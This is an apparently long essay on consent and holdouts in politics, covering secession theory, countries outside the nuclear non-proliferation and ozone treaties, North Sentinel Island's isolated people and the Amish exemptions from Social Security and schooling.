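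The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the better theory of secession depends on how dangerous leaving would be. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to demand proof of oppression first. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia led to war, and where war is likely, only grave injustice could justify the risk. This seems right, but it also gives an advantage to states that threaten violence. If Sweden had threatened to fight, leaving would have been dangerous and Norway's claim would have been weaker. The danger should count for less when the state creates it to keep people in.

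A rich region raises a different problem for Wellman. If oil-rich Alberta left, the poorer provinces could lose money that now pays for public services. Wellman replies that rich people may divorce poorer spouses if they keep supporting them. But no court could reliably make an independent Alberta keep paying, as courts can with a divorced spouse.

These theories don't fit Rhode Island well because it never tried to secede. Buchanan's theory protects a just state's authority over people already inside its territory, and the new United States had no such authority over Rhode Island. If anyone seceded in 1788, it was the nine states that left the Confederation, mostly because one member could block a tax, which is a much weaker grievance than genocide or annexation. Under Buchanan's theory, then, the founding of the United States was unjustified and Rhode Island's refusal to join was excusable,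 unless the Confederation was too loose to count as a state.

Under Wellman's theory, both Rhode Island's refusal to join and Quebec's request to leave are excusable. Rhode Island already governed itself, and the other states could manage without it. If this gave Rhode Island a right to stay out, the other states also had a duty not to interfere. The Senate's bill is harder to reconcile with that duty than an ordinary trade dispute would be.

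### Dissenters among the dissenters

Imagine a province where 550 voters want to leave the country and 450 want to stay. If the whole province leaves, 450 people are taken out against their will. Now suppose 200 of the stayers and 100 of the leavers live in the north. If the north may remain, the number of people who don't get what they want falls to 350, made up of 250 stayers in the south and 100 leavers in the north. But those 100 northerners now have the same complaint the northern majority had before, and if some of them live together in one valley, they can ask for a vote too.

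Critics fear that a right to secede would break countries into ever smaller pieces. Wellman answers that a small group will rarely be able to run a state, so the process soon stops. Beran accepts repeated secession more openly, arguing that a group that claims the right for itself should allow it to groups within its own borders, where that is feasible. This is fair, and it makes a majority think before it demands independence. But groups that are too small or too scattered cannot leave, and they may object as strongly as anyone else. Taken to its limit, Beran's argument leads back to Nozick's starting point, the single person who wants to live under no state at all.

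Votes can't settle where to draw the first boundary either. The lawyer Ivor Jennings observed in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Votes by all Canadians, by all Quebecers and by the Cree would give different answers about northern Quebec, and each answer would be democratic.

A new state may also try to get rid of its dissenters. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, though no major theorist supports such transfers. He thinks every theory of secession, including those based on consent, has to deal with dissenters in the departing territory.

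Rhode Island had this problem without any secession. If the state could refuse to join the Union, Providence could ask why it had to stay out too. The inland majority might have answered that Rhode Island was a single political community, but Rhode Island had itself declined to let a majority of the thirteen states decide for it. Adams's advice to the seaports was consistent on this point, although it also suited his side. A threat to split a holdout therefore sometimes comes from people whom the holdout's government is keeping out against their will, rather than from outsiders as a trick.

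### Never joining and leaving

When a member wants to leave, its partners have usually come to rely on its membership. New Brunswick might not have joined Canada without Nova Scotia, whereas nobody had relied on Newfoundland's membership. This is the best reason to think that a right never to join is stronger than a right to leave.

The argument from reliance supports less than the colonial secretary claimed. If a departure upsets plans that others made in good faith, the leaver may owe them notice, a share of common debts and help adjusting. The duty to negotiate fits those obligations well. But reliance does not explain why a member should have to stay permanently, particularly when it asks to leave within months, as Nova Scotia did. The Supreme Court observed in 1998 that the obligations of 1868 had since "multiplied immeasurably". On that reasoning, leaving becomes harder with every generation,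 even though the people who made the original promise are dead.

The difference between refusing to join and asking to leave also matters less when the outsider already had ties to the members. Rhode Island had never joined the new Union, but it had shared a war, a debt and a market with the other states, and both sides relied on those ties. It owed its part of the debt whether it joined or not, and the other states could have collected that and let it go on trading.

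In Buchanan's theory, the right never to join is much stronger than the right to leave, because a just state has authority over its members but none over outsiders. For Wellman, history matters less than whether both sides can function apart. His argument could be extended to weaken a territory's claim to stay out, as well as its claim to leave, if the members could not keep one another safe while it was outside. Newfoundland's neighbours could wait 82 years for it to join because its absence endangered nobody.

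Founders can also make joining less risky by writing a right to leave into the agreement. Allen Buchanan points out that states unsure how a union will work may need such a promise before they will join. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that members could then threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote, which would restore the veto that Article VII removed. Buchanan answers that leaving should be possible but slow and difficult, requiring large majorities and a waiting period. Ethiopia's constitution contains a right of this kind. A reluctant state gives up less by joining if it can later withdraw. If it stays when it could leave, its partners have better evidence of its consent than the United States had from Rhode Island's two-vote majority.

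## Countries outside the nuclear and ozone treaties

Ratifying a treaty is about as clear a form of actual consent as politics offers. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Founders who need every state's cooperation have had to work around this rule. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which some drafters of AI treaties have taken as a model, for more than half a century. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with a few dozen members and now includes every country.

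### Whom a treaty binds

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country outside a treaty takes on a duty under it only by expressly accepting that duty in writing. Under Article 36, if the treaty's parties offer the country a right, others may presume that it accepts until it indicates otherwise.

Custom is the main way around this. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they think the law requires it, and Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders in this way. International lawyers apply most of the Vienna Convention's own rules as custom to France, India and the United States, which never became parties to it. Nobody asks each state whether it agrees to a custom. Some lawyers say that states consent by not protesting, but this tacit consent meets few of Simmons's conditions. A government may not notice that a custom is forming,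 or that others will count its silence as agreement.

A state can avoid being bound by a rule of customary international law by being a persistent objector, which means protesting openly while the rule is forming and continuing to protest afterwards. A state that comes into existence later cannot do this. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the lines states draw across bays to enclose their waters could not bind Norway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its own coast. Nuclear powers take the same precaution. When 122 governments voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, Britain, France and the United States announced that they would never join and would reject any claim that the ban contributed to customary law.

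A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting to it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines these norms as ones that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2022 that a very large and representative majority of states can establish such a norm without unanimity. A framework could therefore bind holdouts to any rules that merely repeat these norms, such as a ban on attacking others. This reasoning does not extend to a ban on possessing a dangerous technology. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no general prohibition of nuclear weapons as such in either customary law or treaties.

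The United Nations Charter (1945) goes further on paper, since Article 2(6) says that the UN "shall ensure" that non-members follow its principles so far as peace and security require. The jurist Hans Kelsen read this as a claim of authority over states that had never joined, while others read it only as an instruction to the UN and its members. Switzerland, which stayed out until 2002, said the UN's 1960s sanctions against Rhodesia did not bind it, but limited its trade with Rhodesia anyway. The dispute hardly matters now, because the UN has 193 members and can usually rely on promises they have made.

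### Signing under threat

For most of history, a treaty bound a defeated state even if it had signed to avoid destruction. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties changed that. Article 51 gives no legal effect to consent obtained by threatening a state's representative personally, as German leaders threatened the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha in Berlin in 1939. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. A state that signed because the UN Security Council had authorised force against it would probably remain bound, because lawful force does not void a treaty.

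At the Vienna conference, nineteen developing countries proposed extending Article 52 to economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that nearly every negotiation involves some pressure, and that states could use the wider rule to escape treaties they regretted. The sponsors withdrew their proposal, and the conference adopted a declaration that condemns economic coercion without voiding any treaty.

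In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. It observed that a state need not go on trading with another unless it has undertaken to do so. (Rhode Island had such an undertaking from the other states when the Senate threatened to cut off its trade.)

Courts can distinguish between force and trade fairly easily, but the distinction is a poor measure of how freely a state consents. A small country that sells everything it makes to one neighbour may have less choice about a treaty than a large country with a foreign fleet off its coast.

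### Three countries that never joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026), it aims to halt the spread of nuclear weapons and guarantees all members the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The five original nuclear powers are to take steps towards phasing out their arsenals. The treaty recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, could therefore join and keep its weapons, but India, which first tested in 1974, would have to give its weapons up to join.

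Indian governments have always called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. Kant's principle of equality supports them, since five states would hold the rest to a ban that does not apply to themselves. But India also wanted a deterrent against China, and might have refused even a fairer treaty. Pakistan has said that it would join if India did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. It is hard to classify any of the three as a principled or a strategic holdout, because a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon will use whatever argument is available.

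These countries broke no promise to the treaty's members by building weapons, but the members could still decide what to sell them. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. A country with a secret weapons programme could hardly accept those terms, so the rule largely cut its nuclear industry off from foreign suppliers. The suppliers needed no authority over India to do this, because they were deciding who could buy their own uranium and machinery.

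After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without conditions. Neither did, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on them within about three years.

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rule. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian plants and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It did not have to join the treaty or give up any weapons. Supporters argued, correctly, that inspecting part of India's programme was better than inspecting almost none of it, but India had also shown that a large enough customer could refuse to join for forty years and then get much of what members get. Pakistan sought similar terms without success, partly because a Pakistani engineer, A. Q.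 Khan, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### Orders from the Security Council

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and needed to give only one more day's notice. The other parties have never formally settled whether it left.

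After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council made it less important whether the country was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 1718 ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the treaty, and required it to meet a party's obligations either way. Later resolutions banned its exports of coal, textiles and seafood and limited its oil imports. These measures are close to forced inclusion on paper, but North Korea has kept its weapons, and the Council has never authorised an invasion to remove them.

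The Council has never given India, Pakistan or Israel an order like this, and only urged India and Pakistan to disarm. This is partly because North Korea had joined the treaty and then left, while the other three never joined. Other countries had relied on North Korea's promise, and inspectors had caught it breaking that promise before it announced its withdrawal. North Korea also had fewer friends, and the Council's permanent members were more willing to call its weapons a threat to peace.

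The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every UN member. It bars states from helping terrorists or other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass and enforce laws against it, secure dangerous materials and control exports. India and Pakistan both passed new laws within about a year. The resolution was easier to accept because it left their own arsenals alone and because no government had much reason to want terrorists to have a bomb.

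These orders rested on the UN Charter, in which members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, rather than on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was a founding member of the UN, Pakistan joined in 1947 and Israel in 1949. Each had therefore consented to a way of making later decisions, much as a province's representatives can commit it to one in the Canadian Supreme Court's view. But in the 1940s governments expected the Council to deal with particular wars and crises, and few foresaw general laws with no end date. In 2004 India objected on this ground to the Council taking on wider legislative powers. Pakistan, which then held one of the Council's temporary seats, voted for the resolution.

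The agreement was also unequal from the start. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto any resolution, are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. They can make law for the holdouts and block any resolution that would bind themselves. A holdout that accepts the idea of a common authority could reasonably object to this one.

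Iran may become the second state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran and other states protested US and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern about the International Atomic Energy Agency board's finding that Iran had not complied with its inspection agreement. The conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

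In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the agency's board to report Iran to the Security Council, and diplomats told Reuters that the board was almost certain to do so. Less than two weeks later, Iranian lawmakers were trying to speed up a bill to leave the treaty, according to *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026). Iran was still in the treaty on 12 November, when *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, described growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

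The comparison with Israel must make membership look like a bad bargain to an Iranian government. Israel never joined the treaty, is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and took part in bombing Iran's inspected sites. Iran's complaint is weaker because the agency's board had found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Leaving would end Iran's duties under the treaty, but as a UN member Iran would still be subject to the Security Council, as North Korea is.

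### The ozone ban

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy it. They do the same damage no matter which country releases them. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut the production and use of such chemicals and took effect in 1989. A country that stayed out would have benefited from the repaired ozone layer without giving up the chemicals itself, and could have taken over the industries that members were closing.

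The negotiators therefore wrote a trade ban into Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes its stages. Members could no longer import the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, or export them to non-parties from January 1993. By 1993 the ban also covered imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air-conditioners. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts advised in 1993 that customs officers could not identify such goods at a reasonable cost, and the members dropped the idea.

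UNEP's *Article 4* makes an exception to the ban, allowing members to trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to prove this. A government that objects to joining can therefore keep trading if it follows the rules, but the members judge whether it does, and it has no vote when they tighten the limits. Members can also be bound by limits they oppose. The treaty lets a majority speed up the timetable for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member, though in practice they have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it, but a member that declines to ratify counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

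South Korea felt the pressure most clearly. According to the OECD, Korean factories met 36 per cent of the country's demand for the chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the costs of changing over to exceed any aid it would get. But it had exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. Much of that threat came from the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined on 27 February 1992, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, and the members abandoned the proposed ban as unworkable the following year.

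Trade pressure was not enough to bring in most poorer countries. Even with a ten-year grace period, very few besides Mexico had joined by 1990. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. They had a fair case, since rich countries had caused most of the damage. The members created a fund to pay the extra costs of complying, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. Both joined, and membership grew quickly. UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) records that membership became universal that year, when Timor-Leste became the 196th party. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now counts 198.

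India held out for better terms in both treaties. In the ozone negotiations, it asked for money to cover a real cost and then accepted the rules. Nuclear suppliers, however, traded with India while it stayed outside the nuclear treaty.

### Why joining spread

The economist Scott Barrett has studied how a trade ban can make every country want to join a treaty that none would otherwise want to join. In a small example with ten identical countries, a country loses 6 by joining, and each member's cuts give every country, including that member, a benefit of 1. With a trade ban, an outsider loses 1 for each member.

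Suppose six other countries have joined. If the seventh joins too, it gets 7 in benefits and pays 6, which leaves 1. If it stays out and there is no trade ban, it gets 6 in benefits and pays nothing. With the ban, it still gets 6 in benefits but loses 6 in trade, which leaves 0, so it does better to join.

| Other countries already in | Join | Stay out, no ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
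| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Without the ban, a country that joins is 5 worse off than if it stayed out, however many others have joined. With the ban, a country gains by joining once more than five others have joined. Below that point it does better to stay out, so the ban gives no country a reason to join first. All ten could stay out and get 0 each, although they would get 4 each if they all joined.

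Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, solves this with a minimum participation clause. If the treaty takes effect only when seven of ten countries have ratified it, a country loses nothing by signing early, because no one has to make cuts until the seventh ratifies. Once seven have, each is better off than with no treaty, and the other three have reason to join. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, requiring eleven ratifications that represented two-thirds of world consumption. In Barrett's model, the threat of trade sanctions brings every country in, so none ends up restricting trade.

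Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that this happened with the ozone treaty and that its trade restrictions "have not been imposed". The bans took legal effect from 1990, so he must mean that they stopped little or no trade. South Korea's case fits this, since it joined before the bans on exports to outsiders and on products containing CFCs began. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how countries' decisions to ratify affected one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite this work as showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications led other countries to ratify.

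The example leaves out the members' own losses, since the ban also deprives them of customers and suppliers. Suppose each member also loses 1 for every country it refuses to trade with. A country joining six others would then lose another 3 by cutting off the three outsiders, and would end up with −2 instead of 1. It would be better off joining only if more than seven others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg find a similar result when they let outsiders retaliate with tariffs. The tipping point is then always above half of the other countries, so a government that thinks the others are as likely to join as not is safer staying out.

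They also tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. A group could keep trade and contributions to a common good separate, or link them so that free trade depended on contributing. When the gains from trade were fairly small and any one player could impose the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half cooperated successfully. In another 20 groups, the link required four votes out of five and bound those who voted for it to contribute. Three-quarters of these groups adopted it and cooperated successfully. This is good evidence for getting agreement before making threats, although the players all wanted money and none had a principled reason to refuse.

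Threats to impose costly bans may also lack credibility, because members may not carry out a threat that hurts them. Barrett thinks the ozone threat was credible because the ban kept production from moving to non-parties. Members that were closing their own factories did not want them to reopen elsewhere.

Real countries also differ. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that substitutes for CFCs were available, and that for most countries the expected benefits of acting exceeded the costs. Some influential states would have gained by acting alone, so they would have joined a treaty without any ban. Once enough of them had joined, the ban gave the reluctant countries a reason to follow. The fund also helped. If it had paid half of a country's cost of 6, that country would have gained by joining with only three other members. The members paying for the fund, however,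 would have had a higher cost.

### Refusing to deal and claiming authority

The ozone ban places no new legal duty on countries outside the treaty. They may go on making CFCs, but members won't buy them. The ban is therefore compatible with Article 34, whereas the orders to North Korea needed the authority of the UN Charter. Many members also owed non-parties equal treatment under world trade rules, but those rules contain exceptions for protecting health and natural resources, and no non-party ever brought a case against the ban.

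The moral difference is less clear than the legal one. A country can replace one neighbour that stops trading with it, but if 197 stop, they can leave it with little real choice, even though each is only exercising its own freedom. Nozick's dominant association is in a similar position, since it claims no special right but nobody can resist it.

In the ten-country example, the outsider facing nine members ends up with a payoff of 0, the same as if nobody had founded the treaty, so the ban only takes away its free ride. If each member's ban reduced an outsider's payoff by 2 instead of 1, countries would gain by joining as soon as three others had joined, which the founders would like. But the last outsider would then end up with −9 and could fairly say that the treaty had harmed it. In the economic model, founders have no reason to prefer the lighter penalty, because under either one every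 country joins and none is penalized.

The scope of a trade ban also matters. The ozone treaty restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contained them, and lifted the restriction for non-parties that met the same standards. This comes close to the principle of least restrictive means, because a holdout had to stop the harmful conduct but did not have to join. The nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule was similarly limited to nuclear goods. The sanctions on North Korea, by contrast, go far beyond its nuclear industry and cut the income of textile workers and fishing crews who have no say in its weapons policy.

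Refusing to trade, however, only works on a country that wants something the members have. South Korea needed export markets, while India wanted uranium but could manage without much of it for decades. If a government is willing to be poor, members can only withhold their own goods, unless they are prepared to claim authority over it and use force. North Korea has been able to defy the threat of force for twenty years because an invasion would risk the nuclear war that the treaty exists to prevent.

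## North Sentinel Island and the Amish

Governments have sometimes left holdouts alone when the holdouts wanted little from anyone and endangered few people who stayed away from them. India leaves alone the people of North Sentinel Island, who have never agreed to be part of India and drive off nearly everyone who lands. The United States partly does the same for the Amish, a Christian people who live among other Americans and obey most laws but refuse a few.

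### Keeping visitors away

North Sentinel is a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. Maps show it as part of India. No outsider speaks the islanders' language or knows how many there are, though many estimates fall between 50 and 200. For the 2011 census, officials circled the island by boat and recorded the 15 people they saw.

In 1880 a British administrator, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair, the colonial headquarters. All six fell ill, the couple died, and the British sent the children home with presents. Indian parties began landing with gifts in 1967. In January 1991 the islanders took coconuts directly from visitors, though they still warned off those who stayed too long. India ended the visits in 1997, partly out of concern for the islanders' health and way of life.

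A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from the island and from the sea within about five kilometres of it. The government watches from a distance and doesn't prosecute islanders who kill intruders. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted too close. In November 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. Police arrested seven people on suspicion of helping Chau, but gave up trying to recover his body because another landing might have led to a fight.

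In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, crossed to the island in an inflatable boat, blew a whistle for about an hour and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach. Police arrested him two days later, and the Associated Press reported that he could face five years in prison. A court granted him bail on 27 April but barred him from leaving the Andaman and Nicobar Islands until the case ended, according to the local outlet Andaman Sheekha. He eventually paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $161, and had to leave India, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* In May 2026 he published a video of the trip.

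India's zone around North Sentinel Island restricts fishermen, tourists and missionaries to protect the people inside it. Quarantine usually does the reverse, confining people to protect everyone else, as New York did with the typhoid carrier Mary Mallon. Caroline Pearce, who directs the tribal-rights group Survival International, told DW that flu or measles could wipe out a people with no immunity. Polyakov said he was vaccinated against both, but he could still have carried something else.

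Leaving the islanders alone takes a lot of policing. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi says trawlers and poachers often enter the protected waters around the region's tribal reserves and take the sharks, lobsters and turtles that the communities there eat.

### The case for controlled contact

About 50 isolated groups live in lowland South America, where loggers, miners and drug traffickers can reach them far more easily than anyone can reach North Sentinel. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the American anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that governments there should stop leaving such groups alone. They expected outsiders to reach every group eventually, bringing disease without medical care. They preferred planned contact, with translators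 and medical staff who would stay for more than a year.

*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) uses satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. One group was clearly growing and had cleared about 50 hectares, enough for about 400 people. The other seven had cleared 2.6 to 13.3 hectares each, which at nine people per hectare implies populations of about 23 to 120, small enough that one epidemic or raid could wipe them out.

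The study recommends contact only where a group isn't growing and a government can organise the contact well. If a group refuses peaceful contact, the government should protect the group's land better instead. This is more cautious than the editorial, but small gardens show that a group is fragile, and they don't show that contact would save it. The one group that was clearly growing was also, as far as Walker and his colleagues knew, the only one that came out and shot arrows at aircraft, while the others hid. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that hostile groups are desperate.

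Walker and Hill believed that constant medical care and food could bring deaths after contact close to zero. The journalist David Hill replied in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (2015) that one of their examples, the Yora or Nahua of Peru, lost almost half its people within six months. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* calls the examples in Walker and Hill's editorial catastrophic, and adds that Brazil tried forced contact for decades, with devastating results, before adopting a no-contact policy in the late 1980s. Sydney Possuelo, who had run such missions for Brazil, said in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don’t Need the “Protection” of Western Anthropologists* that people still died after a very well-equipped one.

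The critics also doubted that accidental contact was the main threat. David Hill counted five recent cases in Peru in which an isolated group came into lasting contact with outsiders, and found only one that might have begun by accident. In the others, missionaries, loggers or energy companies had gone looking for the group or had an interest in drawing it out. This weakens the argument that contact is inevitable, because a government can more easily refuse a drilling licence than patrol a forest.

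Feather (2015) warned in *Isolated tribes* that companies wanting timber and gas would take over any programme of controlled contact. Peru had already opened about a third of the Yora's reserve to gas extraction. In a statement included in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, a group of Peruvian Indigenous federations called proposals to impose another way of life on isolated peoples "arrogant and irresponsible".

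Both sides agree that many of these groups will die out without better protection, but they disagree about what to do when protection fails. A ministry that can't guard millions of hectares might still be able to staff one clinic for a year. But Peru was already giving poor medical care to groups it had recently contacted, and if a mission goes wrong, nobody can restore the group's isolation.

### Refusing what nobody has explained

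Walker and Hill thought isolated people would probably not choose isolation if they had "full information", meaning they knew contact would not bring massacre or slavery. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, based on interviews. Walker and colleagues report that people who have come out of isolation all say they stayed isolated mainly from fear, and that people want steel tools and new ideas. But nobody can interview those who died after contact or those who are still hiding, and they might have answered differently.

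The fear may also be well informed. Some isolated groups in Peru almost certainly descend from people who survived massacres and debt slavery during the rubber boom a century ago.

The islanders of North Sentinel know that strangers exist, arrive in boats and helicopters, and sometimes bring coconuts. They have also taken iron from two wrecked ships. They know enough to competently refuse visitors, as they do when they shoot arrows at them, even without knowing what the visitors might offer. But they have not refused vaccination, antibiotics, schooling or Indian citizenship, because nobody has been able to describe these to them.

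The Sentinelese don't know about the framework, but that doesn't give anyone a right to land on their island. Explaining the offer would take months of the contact they are refusing, and diseases from that contact might kill them before they understood it. Uninformed agreement would also mean little, just as their accepting coconuts in 1991 was not consent to Indian rule.

Estlund asked why consent should have to meet standards when refusal doesn't. One answer is that people who refuse keep a life they already understand, so they need to know less than people who agree to a new one. That answer would fail if an epidemic had already reached North Sentinel Island, because refusing help would no longer preserve the life the islanders know.

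Isolated people can also change their minds. On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of another Indigenous people, the Guajajara, in north-eastern Brazil, according to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026). A government that respects refusal still has to prepare for isolated people to seek contact, which is why Feather wanted emergency medical help available near them.

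The islanders may not all want the same thing. During the 1991 visit, a young man aimed his bow at the anthropologists, and a woman beside him nudged him until he lowered it. Outsiders have no way of finding out whether she wanted the visitors to stay.

### The Amish and Social Security

The Amish know far more than the Sentinelese about what they are refusing. Social Security, the federal pension and insurance system, began to cover self-employed farmers in 1955. Many Amish refused to pay because they believe that a church must care for its own old and sick members and that insurance hands this duty to strangers. In 1961 tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, while he was ploughing with them, and sold them to collect what he owed. The seizure embarrassed the government and helped the Amish win over Congress.

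Since 1965, self-employed members of such churches have been able to apply for an exemption from the tax if they give up all the benefits. Their church must oppose insurance on principle, have existed continuously since the end of 1950, and support its own dependent members.

These terms discourage people from faking Amish scruples, because they would lose a pension. The 1950 rule is harder to defend. It stops people from founding churches to avoid tax, but it also shuts out a new church whose members hold the same belief just as sincerely. The arrangement works partly because the government can withhold a pension from one person, which it can't do with national defence. The Amish still pay income and property tax.

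In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to employers. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, had hired other Amish workers without paying Social Security tax for them. The justices accepted that paying would violate his faith, but they thought the tax system could not function if believers could withhold taxes for anything they objected to. A pacifist, for example, could withhold the share of income tax that pays for war. They also said that exempting an employer would impose his faith on his employees, an odd objection in this case because Lee's employees were also Amish.

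Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but pointed out that exempting the Amish would probably save the system money, because they would give up more in benefits than they withheld in tax. He worried about having to judge everyone else's religious claims. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to cases where employer and employee both belong to a qualifying church.

### School after the eighth grade

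When Amish parents refuse further schooling, their children live with most of the consequences. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, and a court fined each father $5. The families believed that high school taught competition and worldly success, and that it took children away at the age when they should be learning Amish work and faith.

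The Supreme Court sided with the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for children preparing for Amish life, who were already learning practical skills at home. He also relied on the community's long record of supporting itself and obeying the law, and warned that a group with new ideas about raising children could not expect the same treatment.

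Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because two of the three children had never been asked. Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself objected to high school, so he accepted the result in her case. Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy had not testified, and Douglas thought that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nothing in the record showed a child who wanted to go. But a 14-year-old who disagrees with her father is unlikely to create such a record unless somebody asks her. (Nobody asks most other American teenagers whether they want to attend high school either, and people born under a majority's rules have not agreed to them.)

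### Whether members can leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave such decisions to the community. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that groups have no special rights of their own, but that people are free to associate and live by their association's rules. Outsiders should tolerate even a community that treats its members harshly, provided that anyone may leave. He doesn't require the community to make leaving easy or educate children for life elsewhere. He takes this position partly because he distrusts the alternative, a state with the power to correct every way of life it thinks mistaken. Australian and Canadian officials who took Indigenous children from their families also said they were improving the children's prospects.

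The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that a right to leave is often least useful to the people who need it most. In many traditional communities, girls get less education than boys, marry earlier and learn to put their own wishes last. A woman with six children and no money of her own may be free to leave only in the sense that nobody would physically stop her. She may also love her community and want fairer treatment within it, but a right to leave helps her only if she gives up her life there.

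The Amish fit neither account neatly. They baptise only people old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties, so their church gets actual consent from its members, which few states do. Someone who declines baptism can usually keep close ties with the family, but someone who leaves after baptism faces shunning. Roughly 85 per cent or more of Amish children eventually join. That could mean they are content, or that eight years of school and a family entirely inside the church leave them few alternatives. Torah Bontrager, who fled an Amish community at 15, has campaigned to have *Yoder* overturned.

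Even the Amish exemption from Social Security makes leaving harder. It ends when a member leaves the church, but a retirement pension normally requires ten years of taxed work. Someone who leaves at 60 would have to work until 70 to earn a pension, and could no longer rely on the church for support.

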